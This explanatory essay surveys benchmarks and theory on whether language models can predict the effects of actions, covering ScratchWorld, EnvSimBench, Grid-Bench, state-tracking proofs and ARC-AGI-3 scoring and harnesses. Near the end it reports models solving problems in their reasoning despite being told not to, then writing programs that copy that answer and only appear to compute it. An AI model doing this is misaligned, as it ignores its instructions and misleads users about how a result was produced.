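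A predictor that applies only the law of inertia, copying the old state, therefore gets 490 of 496 fields right, or 98.8 per cent, without predicting any effect of the key press. In the household with 1,000 fluents, where each action changes five, the same predictor would score 99.5 per cent on every action. The same problem is well known in weather forecasting, where repeating the last observation is a strong baseline when the weather changes slowly.

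Lin and Zhang's repair is to score only the changes. The model lists the fields it expects to change and their new values. A listed change is correct if the field really changes and the new value is right. With c correct changes, p predicted changes and g actual changes, the score is:

`F1 = 2c / (p + g)`

This combines precision (the share of predicted changes that are correct, c/p) with recall (the share of actual changes that the model found, c/g). A looser version gives credit for naming the right field even if the value is wrong.

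A model that has learned only that the right arrow adds 40 predicts that the basket moves to 248. This identifies one of the six changed fields, so the model's looser score is 2 × 1 / (1 + 6), or 28.6 per cent. Its strict score is 0 because the predicted value is wrong. Its ordinary accuracy is still 98.8 per cent, because it gets the same six fields wrong as the copier.

Suppose another model correctly predicts the changes to the basket and the score but also predicts a new backdrop. Two of its three predicted changes are correct, which gives 2 × 2 / (3 + 6), or 44.4 per cent. Its ordinary accuracy barely moves, because its only errors are the four changes it missed and the one it wrongly predicted.

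| Prediction | All fields (%) | Changed fields, names only (%) | Changed fields with values (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 98.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Basket moves to 248 | 98.8 | 28.6 | 0 |
| Basket moves to 240, score becomes 8, backdrop changes | 99.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| All six changes, with the right values | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The strict score can't be used when an action changes nothing, because there are no changes to find. Lin and Zhang score those cases separately, by whether the model predicts no change. A model needs to do well on both scores, since one that always predicts a change would fail the no-change cases, and one that copies the state from before the action would fail the rest.

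### Seven models on Scratch projects

ScratchWorld has 892 items, some from users' real projects and others from synthetic projects that each isolate one mechanism, such as collisions or delayed effects. Lin and Zhang got each correct answer by running the project, and kept an item only if a second run gave the same result. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were strong models in mid-2026 but now have successors.

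These are the strict scores for one action in a synthetic project:

| Predictor | Changed fields with values (%) |
|---|---|
| Copying the old state | 0 |
| A simple fixed rule for applying the action | 10.3 |
| Best model with the program hidden (Claude Opus 5) | 30.0 |
| Best model with the program shown (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55.4 |
| Running the project | 100 |

With the program hidden, four of the seven models scored 5 per cent or less, below the fixed rule's score. But nobody could work out from the state alone that catching an apple makes a penguin change costume, so these scores partly reflect missing information. Showing the models the program raised every model's score by 22.3 to 51.7 points.

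The scores with the program shown are more informative, because the model then has everything it needs. The looser and stricter scores differ by at most 6.1 points in this condition, so a model that named the right field usually had the right value too. Most of the loss came from changes that the models left out or invented, rather than from wrong values.

The comparison uses only 17 items, so the order of the models means little, but the gap between 55.4 and 100 per cent is large enough to take seriously.

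All seven models scored 0.0 per cent on the items from real projects where something changed. The models didn't see the programs for these projects, because Lin and Zhang showed programs only for synthetic projects, which were short enough to fit in the prompt. The result is good evidence that a model can't guess how somebody else's game works from a list of its variables, but not that it would fail if it had the rules. Lin and Zhang did not test how well people can guess the rules.

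More reasoning had an uneven effect. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0 per cent on changed fields and 100 per cent on items where nothing changed, as a copier would. As the reasoning setting increased, its score on changed fields rose to 20 per cent and then fell to 14 per cent at the highest setting, while its score on unchanged items fell to 80 per cent. Claude Opus 5 improved unsteadily on both, from 24 to 30 per cent on changed fields and from 56 to 94 per cent on unchanged items.

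The other three tasks cover causes, alternatives and longer sequences. In the first, a model must decide whether a certain event happens during a series of actions and which chain of scripts produces it. The event happens in 60 of the 120 items, so always answering "no" scores 50 per cent. The best model scored 52.5 per cent. The seven models predicted the event in only 12 of their 840 answers, and ten of those predictions were right. No model gave a fully correct chain. The study hid the scripts by default, and without them a model could do little more than guess at the chain.

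In the second task, one thing changes and the model must predict the new outcome. If the basket had started at x = 100, the same key press would move it to 140, where it touches nothing, and the score would stay at 7. A model that had learned "pressing the arrow changes the penguin" would get this wrong. The outcome changes in 33 of the 160 items and stays the same in the other 127. No model did well on both groups. Kimi K3 scored highest on the first, with 40.4 per cent, but correctly predicted no change in only 37 per cent of the second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 19.7 per cent on the first and 100 per cent on the second.

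After 20 actions, the models still got between 88.3 and 94.5 per cent of all fields right. This is about as good as copying, which scored 91.4 per cent on a different set of long synthetic sequences. Accuracy was lower, between 76.3 and 87.5 per cent, for fields that don't show on the screen, such as internal counters. If a model misses one early catch in the fruit game, its score is wrong from then on, and the new level starts at the wrong time.

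In the fruit game, apples also fall and new ones appear whatever the player does. STRIPS ruled this out by assuming that only the agent's actions cause change. *World Agent* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model must predict everything that will change before its next decision, including changes that its own action did not cause.

### With the code in view

Some developers train AI agents in simulated software whose responses come from a language model. This works only if the model correctly predicts each action's effects. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 400 tool calls in 167 simulated environments, such as a fund's records or a login service. For each call, the model receives the full state and the code that carries out the call, so it doesn't have to guess the rules. It must predict the reply and list every change, and its prediction counts as correct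 only if the whole resulting state is right.

A hundred of the calls change nothing, because they either fail or only read data. The seven models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got the state right on 99 to 100 per cent of these calls and on 10 to 23 per cent of the other 300. With their reasoning modes on, they scored 99 to 100 per cent on the first group and 19 to 24.7 per cent on the second. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained nine points from reasoning, and no other model's score changed by more than 2.5 points.

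Liu and colleagues also built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the seven models for some of these groups.

| Changes made by the call | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 100 |
| 1 | 53 | 81 |
| 2 | 22 | 39 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 24 |
| 12 | 0 | 10 |

Part of this fall is expected, because a call with more changes gives Gemini more chances to make a mistake. Gemini got 81 per cent of single changes right. If it had the same chance on each of five separate changes, it would get all five right about 35 per cent of the time (0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35). But it scored only 5 per cent on calls with five changes, so something else also makes those calls harder.

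The number of changes doesn't fully explain the scores either, because they rise again at seven changes. In the original set, nearly all the calls with many changes that models got right either repeated one pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, or copied new values straight from the request. A call that checks a one-time password makes only five changes, but they affect three different records and each needs its own reasoning.

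One of those five changes records the time of the check, which nobody can work out from the code. Qwen3.5 found all five fields but gave a time about 34 seconds off, so its whole answer counted as wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't always recover clock values and similar inputs from the stored state, which limits what exact matching can show. Such values appear in 23 to 28 per cent of the failures on calls with three or more changes.

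This caveat is serious, but it doesn't explain the low scores. GPT-5.4 was right on 48 of the 250 calls that made three or more changes, or 19 per cent. Leaving out the roughly 57 failures that involve such values would raise this only to about 25 per cent. The effect may be larger for calls with fewer changes, which that count doesn't cover. Marking a task as finished, for example, makes two changes, one of which is the time.

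The models also made errors unrelated to clocks. In that example, the state listed the task as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error message saying the task was already completed. In another case, four models rejected three valid wildlife observations. One called them duplicates made within a minute of each other, though they were more than 11 days apart, and the others called ordinary latitudes invalid. The code contained no such rules. The models also often left out new records, such as log entries, that a call should have created.

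A wrong state can be hard to notice because the reply may still be correct. For four of the models, the reply was exactly right in more than half of the failures on calls with three or more changes. An agent training in that simulation would read that its action had succeeded, even though the simulated state no longer matched the state the real software would be in.

The gap between changed and unchanged states also appeared in earlier work on text games. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, found GPT-4 unreliable at predicting how actions change such games. *RLVR-World* (2025) used their data to train a model with rewards for correct predictions. The trained model got 83.7 per cent of unchanged states right but only 33.8 per cent of changed ones. In a version with a right-or-wrong reward, training raised accuracy by 34.7 points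 on unchanged states and 8.9 on changed ones. A reward for predicting whole states evidently has the same weakness as an accuracy score, because a model can get much of the reward by learning when to copy the previous state.

### Sixty-four events on a grid

*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests longer sequences of events in worlds with no clocks or hidden rules. Each world is a grid of about 250 cells in two, three or four dimensions. The model reads the starting grid, the rules and a list of events, then writes out the final grid. An event might reflect a box of cells, grow a region by one layer or slide objects until something blocks them. The order of events matters because an obstacle that appears after one slide can change how far objects move in the next.

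Six models took the test without tools, using up to 128,000 tokens for reasoning and answer. With no events, all six reproduced the starting grid almost perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole grid right 95 per cent of the time after one event but only 13 per cent after 64. The other models did worse on long sequences.

The 95 per cent comes from a task where one event can change many cells at once, so a good model with clear rules and room to reason can make many updates correctly. The low EnvSimBench scores on software calls must therefore depend partly on the code, the exact values it writes and the older models in that study.

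Copying the starting grid is a weak strategy here, because only 51 per cent of the cells have their original values after 64 events. GPT-5.6 Sol got 81.6 per cent of the cells right, but MiniMax M2.5 beat copying by less than two percentage points. Most of the wrong grids after 64 events had errors both in cells that should have changed and in cells that should have ended with their original values, though every model was more accurate on the second kind.

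Newer models have the same trouble when sequences get long enough. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) includes tests of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on lists of updates to variables. The updates are of four kinds:

| Kind of update | Example | What it takes to find the final value |
|---|---|---|
| Written once | x is 4 | Find the only assignment |
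| Overwritten | x is 4, later x is 2 | Find the last assignment |
| Changed relative to itself | add 5 to x | Combine all the changes since the last assignment |
| Swapped | x and y exchange values | Follow each value from one variable to another |

All four models did well on the first two kinds, but on the other two their accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The difference matters for tests of state tracking because a model can answer many questions about blocks or boxes by finding the last sentence that mentions the object.

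### Letting the computer do it

Running the code removes most of these errors. A program that has the complete Scratch project and the software to run it scores 100 per cent on ScratchWorld by definition, because that software produces the correct answers. Lin and Zhang also gave two models ordinary programming tools without the project's code or the software to run it, and the tools helped little. Claude Opus 5's score on changes rose from 30 to 36.9 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 14 to 10.5.

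If somebody states the rules, a language model can write them as a program. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes worlds built from such programs, each checked before use. The programs predicted every state correctly throughout 20-step sequences. A language model that predicted the same worlds one step at a time made its first mistake at step 2.3 on average and never completed a sequence without error.

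A practical assistant should therefore run a simulation whenever it can. But writing the program correctly can be the hard part, as it was for Qwen3.5-27B in the planning tests. And when no one has stated the rules, an agent has to discover them by acting before it can write the program.

### Why updating is harder than copying

Most language models are transformers, whose layers each process all the tokens in parallel. Because the number of layers is fixed, the number of sequential steps does not grow with the length of the text. Copying an old value takes very few steps, because attention can retrieve it. But updating a value may require the result of an earlier update, which may depend on one before that.

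Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and somebody keeps swapping two cups at a time. Whether a swap moves the ball depends on where the earlier swaps left it. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) summarises what theorists have proved about such problems. A transformer of fixed depth that doesn't write out its reasoning can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that very shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve. Most theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, whose circuits get deeper as the input grows. If they are right, no single such transformer can track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects through sequences of every length.

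Widening the network is impractical because, according to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. Adding layers helps much more, because a network can combine updates in pairs. It can merge the first and second swaps into one rearrangement, the third and fourth into another, and so on, then merge the results in the same way. This reduces 64 swaps to one rearrangement in six rounds, and doubling the number of swaps adds only one round.

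Some transformers learn to do this. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to predict where objects end up after a series of rearrangements, and found two methods inside them. One resembles the pairwise merging just described. The other first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements of five objects, and then merges to find the answer.

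A model can get around the limit on depth by writing out its reasoning. If it writes down the cups' positions after each swap, it can read that note and compute the next positions in a few steps. This is progression, with the model's notes as the database. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem of five objects this way. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that with no limit on the written steps, a transformer can imitate any computer program, using the written text as its memory. But if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, the transformer still cannot solve problems outside TC⁰.

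These theorems fit the results on long sequences of swaps, but they don't explain why a model misses half the effects of one key press. A single action sets off a short chain of events that a deep network could in principle follow easily, and the models in ScratchWorld could reason in writing. The theorems also concern what some network could compute, and a trained network may do much less. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, small transformers trained on sequences of up to 256 updates learned the first two kinds well at those lengths but got worse on longer sequences. Networks that carry a running state from one token to the next still did well on the first three kinds.

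Written reasoning has practical limits too. *LEAPS* (2026) reports that as texts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, recall stayed fairly steady but state tracking declined. Two models trained to reason did much worse than their base models, often because they used up their token allowance on reasoning or made a wrong assumption early on.

### Inside the network

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how models keep track of changes when they answer without written reasoning. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes somebody adding, removing or moving objects. At the end, the model has to state what one of the boxes contains.

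A model could update its record of all the boxes as it reads, as STRIPS did. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict each object's location from the internal activity of CodeLlama-13B at the end of the text. For objects that the text mentions, these classifiers were right less than 30 per cent of the time, against about 12 per cent by chance. Classifiers that only had to tell whether an object was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, against about 50 per cent by chance. The model apparently does not keep a full record of the boxes, but retrieves the relevant information when asked about one.

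Regression also works back from the question, but it goes through the actions in order. Tang and colleagues found no sign that the model does this. It seems to collect all the relevant sentences at once, and it handles removal by marking the removed object, which makes that object less likely to appear in the answer. The mark applies to the object, not to the pair of object and box.

This works as long as each object exists only once, as in the standard test, but it should cause a specific mistake in other cases. Suppose a hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, which has no hat. The hat should still be in Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out in 84 per cent of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49 per cent. This violates the law of inertia, because an action on one box changes the model's answer about another. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark inside the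 network, the hat returned to the answer in about 60 per cent or more of the failures.

The larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, did much better when somebody removes a peach and then puts it into a different box. It left the peach out only 1 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for CodeLlama-13B. The mechanism therefore varies between models. Both of these models are old, and the leading models of late 2026 may not work the same way, especially when they reason in writing. Tang and colleagues suggest that written steps help partly because the marks have to last over a shorter stretch of text.

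Researchers also ask whether models should leave the tracking to something outside the network. *When Context Changes* (2026) directly compares giving models a full history of operations with giving them the current state instead. It uses 40 long histories in which some operations, such as aborted ones, do not count. From the full history, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the current state in 9 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Thirteen of Claude's wrong answers named something that had been true earlier, and nine of its attempts ran out of space before it answered. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt gave them the current state.

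*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) finds a similar advantage for agents that keep an explicit record of the current state, once the history exceeds a length that varies by model. It connects such records with the event calculus. Something still has to update the record correctly after each event, and the models in ScratchWorld and EnvSimBench did badly at this step.

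## Games without instructions: finding out what actions do

Someone who doesn't know what a key does can press it and see. The models in ScratchWorld usually had to predict the result of a key press without seeing the rules, while planning tests supply the effects of every action in advance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games in which the player gets no instructions and has to play to find out what the actions change. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet, launched it on 25 March 2026.

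### One game, click by click

Each game has only a four-character code for a name, because a real name might give away what the game is about (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* technical report). In the game s5i5, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and acts by clicking on cells. A language model gets the colours as numbers, with a prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Nothing tells the player which cells are buttons, which belong to objects, or what counts as winning.

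In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize prints some of the notes that Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote for itself while playing s5i5. One line reads:

`9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`

Clicking at (39,4) shortens the piece of colour 9, clicking at (49,18) rotates something, and clicking at (59,11) lengthens the piece of colour 14. Astra had to discover these effect axioms, written here in shorthand. Another line records the current lengths, which are fluents.

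When the player reaches a winning position, the next level begins. The first level is a tutorial so easy that random play sometimes solves it. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. By level 8 of s5i5, Astra was planning sequences such as lengthening piece 8, shortening piece 10 and then shortening piece 8 again.

To avoid other difficulties, the designers made the games deterministic, and nothing moves between the player's turns. The games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects persist, that one thing can be inside another and that some things pursue goals. They don't use letters, numbers or learned conventions such as green meaning "go". To rule out luck, the designers ran programs that made up to a million random moves, and required that no program beat any level after the first.

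### Why the designers count actions

In 2019 Chollet argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. The ARC Prize Foundation accordingly defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. An unfamiliar game requires a player to explore, build a model that predicts what actions do, work out the goal, and plan. McCarthy and Hayes wanted an intelligent entity to have an adequate model of the world, and ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a system needs to build one.

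The number of actions measures experience. A preview competition in the summer of 2025 showed why this measure was needed. It ranked entries by levels completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps in a game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The winning program used a network to predict which actions would change the picture, and the runner-up kept a map of the states it had visited. Both explored as widely as they could in the hope of finding a solution.

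The final version scores each level by comparing the player's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

`S = min(1.15, h/a)²`

A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. The ceiling stops an accidental shortcut from dominating the result. (The technical report gives the maximum as 115 per cent, but the formula as printed squares 1.15 and allows 132.)

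Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of ten actions each. A player takes 20 actions on each of the first two levels and ten on each of the next two, then fails the last. The game's score is:

`(1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 0.52`

A further rule limits the score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15. The overall score is the average over all games.

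### What "humans score 100%" means

The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level at first sight. Half of all attempts took less than 7.4 minutes. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

The launch announcement by ARC Prize (2026) puts humans at 100 per cent, meaning that some people can finish every game and that the scale sets their typical efficiency at 100. An average visitor would not necessarily score 100, because as many as eight of the ten may have failed a given game, and those who gave up on a level don't count toward its baseline. The ARC Prize Foundation replies that six or more people solved many of the games, and that nobody had any training for them. This is enough to show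 that people can solve the games. Leaving out those who gave up also makes the baseline harder to beat, so a model that beats it has done better than the median person who tried.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

The official scores come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private. The March announcement gave 0.26 per cent for frontier AI, while the technical report, dated April, lists 0.5 per cent for the best model. The table adds a July score that Zeng, Wang and colleagues cite as verified in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It also includes ARC Prize's results for Astra and the latest figures, released on 4 December, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

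| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard conditions (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | – |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The two columns differ in the harness, the software that passes each frame to the model and returns its move. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

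OpenAI argued for the second condition. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026), it reported that no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of the game cd82. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on.

The foundation had argued in April that a general intelligence shouldn't need outside help designed for the task. It had good evidence about specialised harnesses. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. This is an argument against building strategies for the games into the software, but a weak argument against letting a model remember its own reasoning, since the people in San Francisco could remember why they had made their last move. ARC Prize now reports both conditions.

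The adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, gives Astra only its own earlier work, so Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at all six reasoning-effort settings, compared with 17.5 to 62.7 per cent under standard conditions. The standard score therefore seems to depend heavily on how well a model writes notes to itself. That skill is useful to compare, but a low standard score is weak evidence that a model can't work out the rules.

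Another objection is that the score doesn't count thinking, which costs money but uses no actions. Astra's run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize publishes the cost next to the score and argues that the number of actions measures how much experience a player needed.

Squaring the ratio also lowered the early scores. Under official conditions a run stops at five times the human baseline, where a level would earn at most 4 per cent, so the launch scores don't distinguish a model that was making slow progress from one that was making none. The designers wanted a steep penalty because a linear score would give half marks to a player who took twice as many actions as a person. Squaring matters less for the newest models. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting,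 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but it found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

It is harder to rule out that developers trained their models on similar games. The foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning though the prompt had not mentioned it. The hidden games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones, so memorised solutions are useless, but practice on thousands of similar games would still make a new one more familiar. Scores on the public games mean little, and the foundation itself released a program that gets 100 per cent on them by replaying human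 moves. NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score on these games from 30 to 100 per cent.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, since the games are small, deterministic and closed, unlike most of life. Marcus, who has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, felt vindicated by Astra's notes (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble in open-ended tasks.

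### Three presses of a button

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that these older models often saw which action had produced a change but failed to infer a correct general rule from it. They also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, or solved a level without learning how the game worked.

Planning researchers have studied a formal version of this step since the 1990s. Given records of the world before and after an action, the task is to find the action's preconditions and effects. Suppose a robot has a command, `press`, and doesn't know what it does. It can observe five fluents, and it tries the command three times:

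| Try | At the door | Has the key | Light on | Raining | Door open | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | door opens, key is gone |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | door opens, key is gone |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no | no | nothing |

If the command fits the STRIPS format, its precondition can require each of the five fluents to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possibilities. Its effects can make each fluent true, make it false or leave it unchanged, which gives another 243. There are therefore 243 × 243 = 59,049 possible descriptions of the command.

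The first try shows that pressing opens the door and uses up the key. Any combination of the five facts that held beforehand might have been necessary, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible preconditions. Pressing might also turn on the light, but the light was already on, so this try couldn't reveal that effect. The other two unchanged fluents might also have been set to the values they already had, so there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of effects and 32 × 8 = 256 possible descriptions of the action.

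On the second try, the command works in the dark and in the rain, so it requires neither light nor dry weather. The light stays off and the rain continues, so the command affects neither. These results leave only 16 descriptions.

The third state differs from the first only in that the robot is not at the door. Since nothing happens, being at the door must be a precondition. The robot may also need the key, and the door may have to be closed, which leaves four possible preconditions. Pressing at a closed door without the key would show whether the key is needed.

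A robot can act before it knows exactly what an action requires. Xuemei Wang's program OBSERVER, from 1995, kept both the strictest and the loosest precondition that fitted its observations. In 2017 Roni Stern and Brendan Juba showed that plans based on the strictest one are safe. Here the robot would press only when it is at a closed door and holding the key, which is sure to work if the world has the assumed form.

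That form includes the law of inertia, and without that law the three tries would establish very little. For example, all three fit the rule that after a press, the light is on exactly when it wasn't raining before. A learner that allows such rules has to treat each of the 2⁵ = 32 states separately, and each could lead to any of the 32. That makes 32³² possible tables, a number with 49 digits, and the robot's tries fill in only three of the 32 rows in a table.

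With 1,000 fluents no table is possible, but a learner that assumes inertia only has to list the few fluents that changed. It can also narrow down the precondition quickly. The first success leaves 1,000 candidate conditions. If the irrelevant facts vary like coin tosses, each further success eliminates about half of those left, so ten more successes leave about one. Part of the saving comes from also assuming that the command has the same effects whenever it works. An effect that depends on circumstances, like those in PDDL's "when" clauses, takes more observations to learn.

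The robot also started with the right five fluents. A player in ARC-AGI-3 starts with 4,096 coloured cells, many of which change at once when a block moves. Inertia becomes useful only after the player recognises the block as a single object with a position. Events the player doesn't control also complicate learning. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player could easily mistake a patrol's step for an effect of the key it had just pressed.

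### Rules written as programs

Zeng and colleagues separate these two jobs in their harness, Schema. The model first decides what the objects and their properties are. It then writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything it has observed, and plans inside it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent without Schema and 95.4 per cent with it, while a combination of two Claude models reached 99 per cent. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better score, so these figures are not comparable with a person's first attempt. But the gain is so large that the reruns probably do not explain most of it.

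Astra worked in a similar way when it could run code. For tu93, it wrote one program to find its way through the maze, then others for combat and the patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

Other researchers have language models translate a text into a formal description and leave the search to a solver. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) supplied the action descriptions, and the models wrote only the objects, the starting state and the goal. Each of the three models tested solved at most 20 per cent of the Blocksworld problems with 30 blocks when it had to plan alone. Gemini 3 Flash was always right when it wrote PDDL for a planner, even with 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model, fell to 30 per cent at that size. Its most common errors were adding starting facts that weren't in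 the text and leaving out goals. Its score rose to 100 per cent when it translated one sentence at a time.

A short text can also describe a very large problem, such as 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in one stack. For such cases, Jiang and colleagues had the model write a program that generates the PDDL file. The best models then made no mistakes on the benchmark, which had up to 100 blocks, floors, locations or children. The older model's errors were mostly in loops, such as one that sent children to the wrong places to wait for their sandwiches.

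The Blocksworld task in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* by Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) included writing the actions themselves. The other tasks were logic puzzles and scheduling meetings, which the models expressed as constraints or Python programs. Of 2,000 programs, 1,791 ran and produced an answer. Between the smallest and the largest third of the problems, correctness fell from 70 to 51 per cent for planning a day of meetings in several places, and from 90 to 78 per cent for the logic puzzles.

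Some programs failed because the model called functions that don't exist. A less obvious error was copying an answer instead of computing it. The models usually solved the problem in their reasoning before writing the program, although the prompt told them not to, and about 9 per cent of the programs that ran copied some or all of that answer. When the answer was wrong, the 19 programs that simply printed it were wrong too. Of the 84 that searched for a solution in such cases, about a third were right, but 37 reached the same wrong answer. Amonkar and colleagues stopped the models from solving nearly all problems early, without losing accuracy, by hiding each problem's values until the program ran.

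A solver can't detect that a description leaves out an effect, because in PDDL any fluent not listed in an action's effects stays the same. Astra could discover such an omission in tu93 when the next frame differed from its prediction. When a model translates a text into PDDL, the error shows up only when someone carries out the plan or compares the file with a correct one.
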